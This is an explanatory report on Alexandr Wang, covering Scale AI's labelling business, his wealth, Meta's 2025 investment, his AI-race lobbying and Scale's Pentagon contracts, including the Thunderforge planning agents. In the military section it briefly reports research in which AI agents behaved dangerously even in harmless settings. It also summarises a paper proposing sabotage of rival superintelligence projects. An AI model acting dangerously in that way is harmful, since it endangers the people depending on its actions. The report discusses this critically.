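# Alexandr Wang: Scale AI, his fortune and his influence on US AI policy

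## How did Scale AI make Alexandr Wang a billionaire?

Alexandr Wang is an American entrepreneur who founded the data company Scale AI in 2016, at 19, and became a billionaire through it at 24. Since June 2025 he has been the first chief AI officer of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He heads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds the company's AI models, according to his official profile, Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. As head of Scale he briefed members of Congress on AI and China while the company sold AI services to the Pentagon, and he now runs Meta's AI work while chairing Scale's board. Because of these overlapping roles, anyone weighing his advice to the government has reason to ask where his money came from and what it still depends on.

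Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) told a House committee that AI progress depends on processing power, algorithms and data, but that in his student days "almost no one was thinking seriously about data." He and Lucy Guo founded Scale, and that summer they won backing from Y Combinator, a startup incubator then led by Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Guo left in 2018 over what she called a "division in culture and ambition alignment", according to Contrary Research.

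### From a street photo to a trained model

Scale's original business is data labelling, in which people tag, write, rank or correct the examples an AI model learns from. For example, a carmaker might want its cars to stop for pedestrians. It has video from cameras on test cars, but to a computer each frame is only a grid of coloured dots. A worker draws a box round every pedestrian and dog in a frame and tags each box. The model then receives the same frame without the boxes and predicts where the pedestrians are. Training software measures how far the prediction is from the worker's box and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next prediction is closer. After enough frames, the model can find pedestrians in video that nobody has labelled.

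General Motors and Toyota were among the customers for this work. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) compared the service to a more tailored version of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Chatbots need a different kind of label. A language model first learns to predict the next word in billions of snippets of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant. Workers then write examples for it to imitate. *From MIT dropout to AI mogul* (Ngo, 2025) lists haikus, news summaries and stories in Xhosa and Urdu among the tasks Scale gave them.

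The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Typically, the model writes two or more answers to a question and a worker ranks them. Developers train a second model on thousands of these rankings to predict which answer a person would choose. They then use the second model's scores to train the chatbot, making high-scoring answers more likely. Workers also correct factual errors.

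Scale grew from a mid-sized supplier into a large one by selling data to chatbot developers. According to Wang, its customers included Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Weinberg's *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* puts sales in the first half of 2024 at almost $400 million, nearly four times the figure a year earlier. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) gives revenue of $870 million for 2024, just under $1 billion for 2025 and $2.5 billion over the company's whole history. Roughly three-quarters of Scale's total revenue therefore came in those two years.

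### The people who do the labelling

In 2023 about 240,000 people were earning money through Remotasks, the website where Scale gave out work, according to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023). Many lived in Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines. A worker in Venezuela labelling images for self-driving cars might make $1 an hour, while specialist contract roles that required knowledge of law, medicine or a foreign language paid around $40. Neither Remotasks nor Scale mentioned the other on its website, and workers who spoke to The Verge were largely unaware of the connection. One of them complained of making somebody a billionaire for "a couple of bucks a week."

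Wang told Congress that the marketplace paid out nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024, which is more than half of Scale's $870 million in revenue. That would average about $2,100 each for 240,000 people, but the workforce had changed since 2023, and hourly rates differ by a factor of forty, so the average is a poor guide to what individual workers earned.

Wikipedia's article *Scale AI* records that a former employee sued the company in December 2024, accusing it of wage theft and of misclassifying workers as contractors when the law would count them as employees. In January 2025 a second former employee filed a similar suit, and several contractors also sued, alleging psychological harm from disturbing material they had seen in their work. If the misclassification claims succeeded, Scale's labor costs could rise, because employees can claim a minimum wage and overtime and contractors generally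 cannot. Payments to workers were already taking more than half of revenue.

### A fortune on paper

Wang got rich because he owned about 15% of Scale and investors kept paying more for its shares, not because of the company's profits. When a fund buys new shares in a private company, the company's valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. A founder's wealth on paper is his percentage of that valuation.

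| When | Valuation of Scale | 15% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $4.2 billion to $5.9 billion (implied) | $630 million to $890 million |
| 2024 | $13.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| June 2025 | $29 billion | $4.4 billion |

In 2023, Forbes valued Wang's 15% stake in Scale at around $630 million. Scale put it at $890 million, so even by the company's estimate the stake did not make him a billionaire. In January of that year, Wang announced that he was cutting 20% of the staff because many clients were going through what he called "a painful market correction." ChatGPT's success then led every large AI developer to look for labellers, and the 2024 funding round valued Scale at nearly twice its 2021 value.

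His title of youngest self-made billionaire followed the same pattern. Forbes gave it to him in 2021, but by its own estimate he no longer qualified by mid-2023. He was back by April 2025, when Forbes's annual list put his fortune at $2 billion and named him the youngest self-made billionaire in technology. Entrepreneur's *Meet Alexandr Wang, the 28-Year-Old Who Went from MIT Dropout to Billionaire* called him "still" the youngest that June, without mentioning the gap. In October 2025 he lost the title again, to Shayne Coplan, the 27-year-old founder of the betting market Polymarket. Coplan soon lost it to the founders of Mercor, a younger company that competes with Scale in supplying human experts to AI developers.

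### What Meta paid for

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale for 49% of the company, which implies a valuation of just over $29 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta paid in cash for a non-voting stake.

Scale then paid the cash to its shareholders as a dividend, according to *New details emerge on Meta’s $14.3B deal for Scale* (Bort, 2025), which cited Bloomberg. Because Meta did not buy their shares, investors and staff with vested equity (shares they had already earned) took the money and remained shareholders. Each holder's payout depended on the size of the holding. Accel, an early backer, stood to receive $2.5 billion.

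With a 15% stake, Wang would receive about $2.1 billion from a full payout. He would also keep between 7% and 8% of Scale (15% of the 51% that Meta did not take), worth another $2.2 billion at the deal price. Nearly all his wealth had been an estimate until that month, when the deal turned up to half of it into cash.

The two sums total $4.4 billion, which lies between the published estimates. Fortune (2025) gave his net worth as $3.6 billion, a figure from Forbes. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put his cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. Tax could explain the lower figure. Federal and Californian taxes on investment income total about 37% at the top rate, which would take some $800 million from the cash and reduce the total to almost exactly $3.6 billion. That is a guess at Forbes's method, and a discount for shares that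 are hard to sell would have a similar effect. Bloomberg's figure would be right only if his stake was above 17% or he also received equity from Meta.

Estimates of his fortune have not risen since. *Who Is Alexandr Wang?* (Qasid, 2026), published by the Indian news channel NewsX in June 2026, put it at $3.2 billion, though NewsX is a fairly weak source. The Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, is a better check. Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026) reports that it took $4.4 billion to make the list in September 2026 and that the youngest person on it was 30. Wang was 29, so he was not on the list, and Forbes must have put his fortune below $4.4 billion.

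At the 2024 valuation, 49% of Scale would have cost $6.8 billion. Meta paid $7.5 billion more than that, for some mixture of a year's growth and Wang's services. CNBC (2025) described the investment as primarily a way to hire him and a handful of his employees. Dennis Cinelli, Scale's finance chief, disagreed, telling CNBC that people "mischaracterize" the deal. By Forbes' count, only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with Wang.

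Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and when the company named a new chief executive in July 2026, the announcement by Scale AI (2026) quoted him as "Founder and Chairman of the Board." He may have more power there than the title suggests. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported, based on one unnamed source familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer the voting rights on its 49% stake to Wang, who had not had voting control before. This is consistent with a Scale spokesperson's statement that Meta has no voting power, since the votes could have gone to Wang. Scale also said that the agreement would "substantially expand" its business with Meta, which is now its largest outside investor, one of its customers and its chairman's employer.

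Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already made deals to hire a startup's leaders without formally taking over the company. Microsoft hired the chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection in 2024, Google hired the heads of Character.AI, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. Unlike them, Meta also took a very large shareholding. Semafor reported at the time that some journalists called the deal an acquisition disguised as an investment to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Dan Primack, the business editor of Axios, pointed out that US antitrust regulators can review deals that do not hand over control, so Meta's non-voting shares did not exempt the deal from review. No regulator has unwound the deal, and Scale was still a Meta-backed company in December 2026.

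### Scale without its founder

Customers reacted quickly. OpenAI said it had been winding down its work with Scale, and according to several press reports, Google and Elon Musk's xAI paused theirs. All three compete with Meta, and a labelling company sees what its clients are trying to teach their models. In July 2025 Scale's interim chief executive, former strategy chief Jason Droege, laid off 200 people, about 14% of the workforce.

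The business survived the deal. Cinelli said in the autumn that the data side had grown every month since then, that the company had $1 billion on its balance sheet, and that it was hiring again. Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year of revenue ever and reported that the data business had become profitable. Both statements come from the company. Newcomer reported that, before the deal, Scale had been on course for $2 billion of revenue in 2025. It took in about half that. Revenue grew by at most 15% over 2024, whereas sales had nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2024.

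Droege moved investment away from labelling and towards applications, the AI systems that Scale builds for companies and governments. In Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), he put applications revenue at $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large." Applications revenue more than doubled in the second half of 2025, and Scale expected it to roughly double again in 2026. New customers included the Mayo Clinic, BP and the insurer Allianz.

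Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) took his appointment as a sign that Scale now sees itself more as a seller of AI to large organisations than as a data supplier. The company expected applications to overtake data within 18 months.

The labelling business that made Wang's fortune has kept cutting staff. In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that prepares data for frontier models, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in the work and was restructuring the team around customers' current needs. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, so at least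 some of the business Scale lost in 2025 may have come back. Full-time headcount had fallen to about 1,300 by mid-2026, and the revenue target for the year was a little over $1 billion.

Fenkell (2026) wrote on the company's blog, in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, that Scale does not train models for Chinese labs or sell them data, and that it has given up revenue as a result. He did not say how much.

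## What did Wang want Washington to do about AI and China?

Wang wanted the government to treat AI as a war with China that America could lose, to spend far more on AI, and to put a much larger share of that money into data, which Scale sold. He was telling Washington that data is a matter of national security years before Scale said so on its blog.

### The argument

In *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay in his newsletter, Wang wrote that the winner on AI this decade "will be economically and militarily dominant for the next 50 years." He expected that within ten years AI would plan battles and steer swarms of drones better than people can, making aircraft carriers "giant targets in the sea." He compared the change to the arrival of the atomic bomb. In *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies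 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said that AI progress compounds, so there might be a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic" in which a lead lasts.

That is thin support for a 50-year claim. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb, his own comparison, lasted four years.

He then argued that AI depends on compute, algorithms and data, and that Washington neglects data. He made this case most fully at a July 2023 hearing, whose transcript the House Armed Services Committee published as *Man and Machine* (2024). Andy Kim, a Democratic congressman, asked whether AI weapons would spread to many countries. Wang said nearly everyone would have access to the technology, since anyone can download open models such as the United Arab Emirates' Falcon. But he said commercial models were trained on essentially no military data and would do poorly on military problems without it. If two armies start from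 the same model, the one with better data ends up with the better system. The Pentagon has the world's largest fleet of military hardware to collect that data, but Wang said it overwrites the hard drives or leaves them in closets. He wanted it to store the data centrally and label it.

In April 2025 Wang told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that China was building data-labelling bases in seven cities, subsidising the work with vouchers and tax breaks, and spending billions a year on AI-ready data (data cleaned, labelled and stored so that AI systems can use it). He also described China's spending on chips and its efforts to export Chinese models. He concluded that the United States had to "not only match but exceed" China's intensity.

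### What he asked for

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). It also pointed readers to a letter on Scale AI's website with five steps for the new administration. Wang's April testimony repeated most of them and added several more.

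| Proposal | Where | What Scale stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on AI, split 60% on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms | Letter | A bigger government market for its main product |
| Set up a task force to review rules that affect the AI workforce | Letter | Perhaps looser rules on contract workers (inference) |
| Make all federal agencies AI-ready by 2027 | Letter | More of the data work it already did for the Pentagon |
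| Produce the world's cheapest energy | Letter | Little directly, though its customers could train more models (inference) |
| Regulate AI by sector and use, with federal standards for testing it | Letter | Demand for its test and evaluation services |
| Create a National AI Data Reserve | April testimony | Contracts to prepare the data (inference) |
| Start a flagship AI agent programme at every agency within a year | April testimony | Demand for the kind of agents it was building for the Pentagon |
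| Set a single federal AI standard | April testimony | Lower compliance costs, as for any AI company (inference) |
| Promote US technology abroad | April testimony | Help with foreign sales (inference); it already worked with Qatar's government |

Scale was well placed to win the new contracts, but no document shows that it would have. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2023) had asked senators for $500 million to make government data AI-ready and $100 million for test and evaluation. The same statement described Scale's work labelling data for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and announced a new Scale laboratory for evaluating models. In 2023 Wang wanted the Pentagon's data to be AI-ready within ten years, but by the 2025 letter he had become more impatient and gave every agency about two years.

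Of Wang's proposals, the 60/30/10 split could have brought Scale the most money. Wang attributed the split to the leading technology companies and said that the government spends about 90% of its AI money on algorithms and 10% on compute and data combined. His letter cites no source for either claim. Data's 30% share of the $5.5 billion that President Biden requested for AI in 2024 would have been $1.65 billion, nearly twice Scale's total revenue that year.

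The split is also hard to reconcile with what the industry spends. In written testimony for an April 2026 House hearing on China, Kyle Chan put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year. If most of that is compute, Wang's ratio implies data budgets of around $300 billion. Scale, one of the biggest data suppliers, was aiming for revenue of a little over $1 billion. Companies do a lot of data work in-house, and some of their computers serve ordinary cloud customers, but these factors would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

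Wang's workforce proposal was partly a call for training, but he also asked Congress to make sure that policies were "flexible enough to enable this new kind of work to thrive." Former workers had just begun suing Scale for treating them as contractors, so flexible rules on worker classification would have been worth a lot to the company. Neither the letter nor the testimony mentions contractor law, so the connection to the lawsuits is an inference.

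The National AI Data Reserve would be a central store of "all relevant government data", which agencies could share and use to build AI systems. Wang also suggested tax credits to encourage private companies to produce data. His written statement does not discuss the obvious privacy problem, which is that government data includes tax and health records. At the same hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, argued that AI regulation should start with limits on collecting and sharing personal data. He was talking about companies, but pooling government data raises the same concern.

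The single federal standard was meant to replace differing state laws, an approach called federal preemption. Wang pointed out that state legislators had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions. He wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, just as it punishes hacking but does not regulate laptops. He also feared a repeat of 5G abroad, where he said Chinese equipment had spread because Washington had not promoted an alternative. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write testing standards and spread them through a network of government AI safety institutes that excluded China.

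Some critics called ideas like these self-interested hype, a charge Albergotti mentions and rejects as simplistic. Wang founded Scale because he thought the field was neglecting data, so he would have given Congress much the same advice whether he was sincere or purely commercial. His motives are therefore a poor guide to whether he was right, and they are harder to check than his figures.

### The spending figures

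In the essay, Wang compares military spending on AI in 2020. He puts it at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and $800 million to $1.3 billion for the Pentagon, so China spent about twice as much. Because the Pentagon's total budget was nearly four times the PLA's, China's AI spending was about eight times as high as a share of its budget, which Wang rounded up to "10x."

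His source for China was *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET looked at the same numbers and concluded that the PLA's AI spending was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military." One of the study's researchers also wrote, in *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, that the two countries spend "roughly the same amount on military AI." The conclusions differ mostly because the American figure leaves out a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, while autonomous vehicles account for 35% of the Chinese AI contracts that CSET counted. With those systems included, the Pentagon spent $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is more than China spent in dollars. As a share of budget, China's spending falls from eight times the American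 level to a little over twice.

The CSET numbers that Wang quoted do not support his conclusion. However, CSET could only estimate a minimum for China and thought that the most expensive projects were probably secret, so the true figure could be well above $1.6 billion.

At the July 2023 hearing he used a different comparison, saying that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year. His December statement gives the figures he probably used, $14.75 billion for China's government and $5.5 billion in Biden's request. But CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023) gives the same $14.75 billion as the research firm IDC's forecast for China's whole AI market, including private companies. Wang was almost certainly comparing all Chinese spending on AI with spending by the U.S. government alone. When a congressman asked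 about private investment, he conceded that America's was "an incredible sum", then said that China was "investing 3X more" in military AI, although his own essay put that ratio at about two.

Two errors in Wang's April 2025 testimony exaggerate the scale of the Chinese state's activity. He said that China was expected to spend at least $110 billion on chip manufacturing that year, citing a Reuters story about a forecast by SEMI, the chip industry's trade body. SEMI's figure was for worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment, and China's share was $38 billion. Wang also said that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in half a year, but the newspaper article he cited was about China's public sector, which is much broader than the PLA.

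The tenfold figure changed as people repeated it. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, opened the 2023 hearing by correctly describing it as a percentage of the military budget. Later, his colleague Elissa Slotkin said that China was investing "at least 3 times, and in some cases 10 times" as much as America, without mentioning budget shares. Wang didn't mention them in his letter to Trump either, writing that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption." He gave no source. He most likely reused the old ratio, which would mean he turned a twofold difference in dollars into a tenfold one.

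Private investment, by contrast, is much higher in the United States. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* (2025) cites Stanford figures of $109.1 billion for the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion for China, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. The Pentagon's plans have also changed greatly since 2020. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, its request for a single autonomous warfare group rose from $225 million for 2026 to $55 billion for 2027. The 2027 figure is a request, not an appropriation, but it is about twenty times Wang's highest estimate of what the PLA spent on AI in 2020.

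### Has China caught up?

In his April 2025 testimony, Wang said that China led on data, America led on compute, and the two were tied on algorithms. His claim about compute has held up best. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Wang had told CSIS that a new Huawei system offered twice the computing power of Nvidia's best but used five times the electricity, "almost a perfect trade" for a country that builds power plants quickly. The trade works only if Huawei can make enough chips, and Epoch found that Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia.

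The claim about data is the weakest. Wang cited China's spending and plans, including an unpublished Scale analysis, but offered no measure of what the data had achieved. He had also given Congress reasons to doubt the claim in 2023, when he called military data "a jump ball" and said that surveillance of Chinese citizens would be "of very limited help" to the PLA. CSET found that the PLA struggled to get some of the data its weapons need, such as radar signatures, partly because it has little combat experience. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET's review of 59 Chinese journal articles, found that many of the defence experts who wrote them worried that their own military was behind America's in developing and fielding AI.

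Wang was more accurate about Chinese models in 2025 than in 2023. He told the 2023 hearing that China would be slower to invest in large language models because they are hard to censor. Within two years he was listing Chinese models that he said rivalled the best American ones, and he told CSIS that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were "certainly on par." The letter to Trump describes Chinese models as "more than a year behind" in 2023, which makes the catch-up look faster than he had thought it was, since he had put the gap at a year at most in his essay.

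By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, as AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In October, Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months for open-weight models generally. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, a three-month lag is impressive given how much less computing power Chinese labs have, and it supports Wang's point that compute alone will not decide the race.

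Wang's best-known claim about Chinese compute was partly wrong. In January 2025 he told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export controls barred from China. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a weaker version designed for the Chinese market. The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, many of them versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. Wang's number was plausible, but most of the chips were probably not H100s. In May he told CSIS that DeepSeek and Alibaba had succeeded with "many fewer computational resources" than American labs, thanks to better algorithms and data.

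### A strategy of mutual sabotage

In March 2025, six weeks after the letter to Trump, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Two years earlier, Wang had told Congress that even human-level AI was an "ill-defined concept" and that predicting its arrival was a distraction.

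The central idea of "Superintelligence Strategy" is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country may be able to dominate every other, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would try to stop the project. They could spy on it, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Because each country knows that the others can do this, none makes an all-out bid for dominance. "Superintelligence Strategy" also opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond.

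This fits parts of Wang's lobbying. The paper also calls for competition in military AI and chip manufacturing, and most of the letter is about using existing AI. A government could do all of that without racing to superintelligence. But Wang's essay promised the winner 50 years of dominance, which rivals would use sabotage to prevent under MAIM. Schmidt was no more consistent. In April, testifying beside Wang, he told the House committee that superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that "it is crucial that America get there first."

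Critics mostly doubted that the deterrent would work. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but there is no clear point at which a training run becomes intolerable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Sabotage might only delay a project, and bombing another nuclear power's data centres could start the war the policy is meant to prevent. The threat may not deter anyone if a government would be reluctant to carry it out.

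### Objections to the race

At Web Summit Qatar in February 2025, the journalist Felix Salmon asked the audience whether they agreed with Wang's slogan that America must win the AI war, and far more people disagreed than agreed. Wang replied that AI would transform national security and that China could use it to leapfrog Western militaries. An international audience had less reason than Congress to want an American victory, so the vote mainly indicated how people received the message abroad, among the countries he hoped would choose American technology.

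The wider objection is that talk of a race can help to create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argues that such rhetoric encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder, whether or not the other side is racing. Wang lent this argument some support when he told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." But he also wanted standards that would prevent major harm, and he told CSIS that the Pentagon should deploy AI quickly but test it properly.

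His main answer was that China had already chosen to compete. He cited its 2017 AI plan, which called AI a chance for "leapfrog development". He also said that when he visited Chinese AI companies in 2018 or 2019 (his accounts differ), they were all working on facial recognition and surveillance. At the 2023 hearing Matt Gaetz, a Republican congressman, raised Elon Musk's view that China shares America's interest in keeping AI under human control. Wang thought it "a stretch to say we are on the same team", and pointed to China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs.

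That is good evidence of how Beijing uses AI, but it does not rule out agreement on narrower dangers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later study of what the PLA wants to buy, recommends both countermeasures and talks. It describes binding commitments as unlikely but argues that continued discussion could produce minimum technical standards for AI that advises commanders, and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Wang, by contrast, wanted America to set its testing standards with allies and without China.

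## What did Scale sell to the government, whom did it know there, and did policy follow its advice?

Scale had been selling AI work to the Pentagon for more than four years when Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war. The contract values it announced were usually ceilings, the most the government may spend under a contract. A ceiling can be far above the obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed.

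### The contracts

| When | Buyer | Work | Ceiling | Known commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army Research Laboratory | Methods for building labelled datasets | $110.2 million | $105.6 million |
| January 2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Test and evaluation | $249 million | None recorded |
| November 2024 | Defense Information Systems Agency | Project Ascend prototype | $1.3 million | About $1 million |
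| March 2025 | Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) | Thunderforge, AI for military planning | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| August 2025 | Army Research Laboratory | AI research | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by September 2025 |
| September 2025 | CDAO | Any Scale product, including Donovan | $100 million, raised to $500 million in May 2026 | $40.7 million for the first project |
| Unclear | Army and DIU | Data for the Robotic Combat Vehicle | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
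| Unclear | Defense Department | AI agents for an airborne command post | $32.2 million | Unclear |

The first contract brought in the most confirmed money. HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, a copy of the federal spending record, shows that the Army used almost all of the contract's maximum value before the work ended in 2024. The Pentagon announced that it had received one bid. Forbes estimated, according to Semafor, that Scale had received about $60 million from all its government contracts by mid-2023. If the Army committed money at a steady pace, its contract alone would have accounted for about $73 million by then, so the estimate looks slightly low unless payments lagged behind commitments.

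The $249 million in Scale's 2022 agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of CDAO, was probably the limit for 79 vendors together. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI wins JAIC BPA* relayed Scale's announcement that JAIC had made it a "government-wide AI partner." A JAIC notice shows that 79 vendors received such agreements, with a limit of $15 million for each award. The agreements allowed agencies to order AI testing but did not require them to, and HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* records no orders from Scale. HigherGov also shows none for the other 78 vendors, so the data may be incomplete.

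The second Army contract had more competition, with 11 bids. Scale AI (2025) called it "a $99 million contract", but three weeks after the award the Army had committed only 2% of that, according to HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011*.

The CDAO agreement is now the most important. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported that the first project was for AI-ready data and that Scale would work on secret and top secret networks. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) says that any part of the Defense Department can order Scale's products at pre-negotiated prices, without a new competition, and that CDAO pays some of the bill. One product, Donovan, uses generative AI to search large numbers of reports and other documents and help officers and intelligence analysts make decisions. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department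 Deal* (2026), Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original $100 million.

If the Pentagon did commit nearly all of that $100 million, and if it spends the $32.2 million for the airborne command post, the known total since 2020 is about $240 million. This six-year total is about a quarter of what Scale took in during 2025. Thunderforge, the vehicle work and any classified contracts would add to it. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, counts only $12.3 million in defence contracts during Trump's second term. That is less than the first CDAO project, perhaps because the count leaves out "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible deals that bypass most procurement rules.

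Under one of the smaller awards, Scale AI was to collect and label data so that the Army's robotic vehicles could navigate off-road and in extreme weather. Federal Compass' *PROJECT ASCEND PROTOTYPE OTHER TRANSACTION AUTHORITY (OTA)* records the $1 million prototype. The $32.2 million award, listed in BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, is for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, a plane from which the president could command American forces in a nuclear war.

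Scale is still a fairly small military contractor. Fortune reported in 2024 that the largest Pentagon contract specifying AI since fiscal 2023 was a $117 million contract with the technology firm ECS. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* names Palantir, MITRE, ECS, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as dominating federal AI contracts by value.

### Thunderforge

DIU, the Pentagon office that contracts with commercial technology firms, hired Scale to build a faster way of planning military operations, with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril as partners. To plan a large one, staff officers need to know which units are ready, where ammunition is stored and how much weight each bridge on the route can bear. Much of this data sits in old, incompatible computer systems, and gathering it takes hundreds of hours, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

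Thunderforge uses AI agents, which are language models that can take a series of actions with other software. The agents search military databases for information relevant to the plan, draft several courses of action, run them through simulations against an enemy, and compare their advantages and risks. Several agents work in parallel on different parts of the fight, such as sea and air, and look for weaknesses that the human planners missed. Officers review the results and decide what to do.

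The first users of Thunderforge were the US military headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that the Pentagon would extend the system to its other commands if it met expectations. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. The command tested some of the tools in June 2025. Public accounts of the exercise do not show whether the tools improved the plans or saved time. Scale also faces competition from the startup Smack Technologies, which won a deal in October 2026 for an AI prototype for joint military campaigning, as *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reported.

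Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at DIU, has openly discussed its main technical problem, warning in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. An officer would catch that error, but a wrong fuel estimate deep in the plan would be much harder to spot.

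Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) described a growing body of research in which agents built on well-known language models behaved dangerously even in harmless settings. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argued that the greater danger of military AI is to human judgement, because research suggests language models can undermine people's thinking. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that military AI increases the risk of civilian harm and that the government's safeguards were inadequate even under Biden.

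Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight", though Tadross told IEEE Spectrum that operators would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", judging options rather than managing each step. In a paper promoting the idea, Scale AI compared the advantage to making three chess moves for every one by the opponent. But the more carefully officers check each plan, the smaller that advantage becomes, and in a war they would be under great pressure to check less.

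### Testing its own customers

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, chose Scale as the first outside company to assess AI models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research lab would together write tests on subjects including mathematics, reasoning and coding. The tests would be voluntary for developers, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025).

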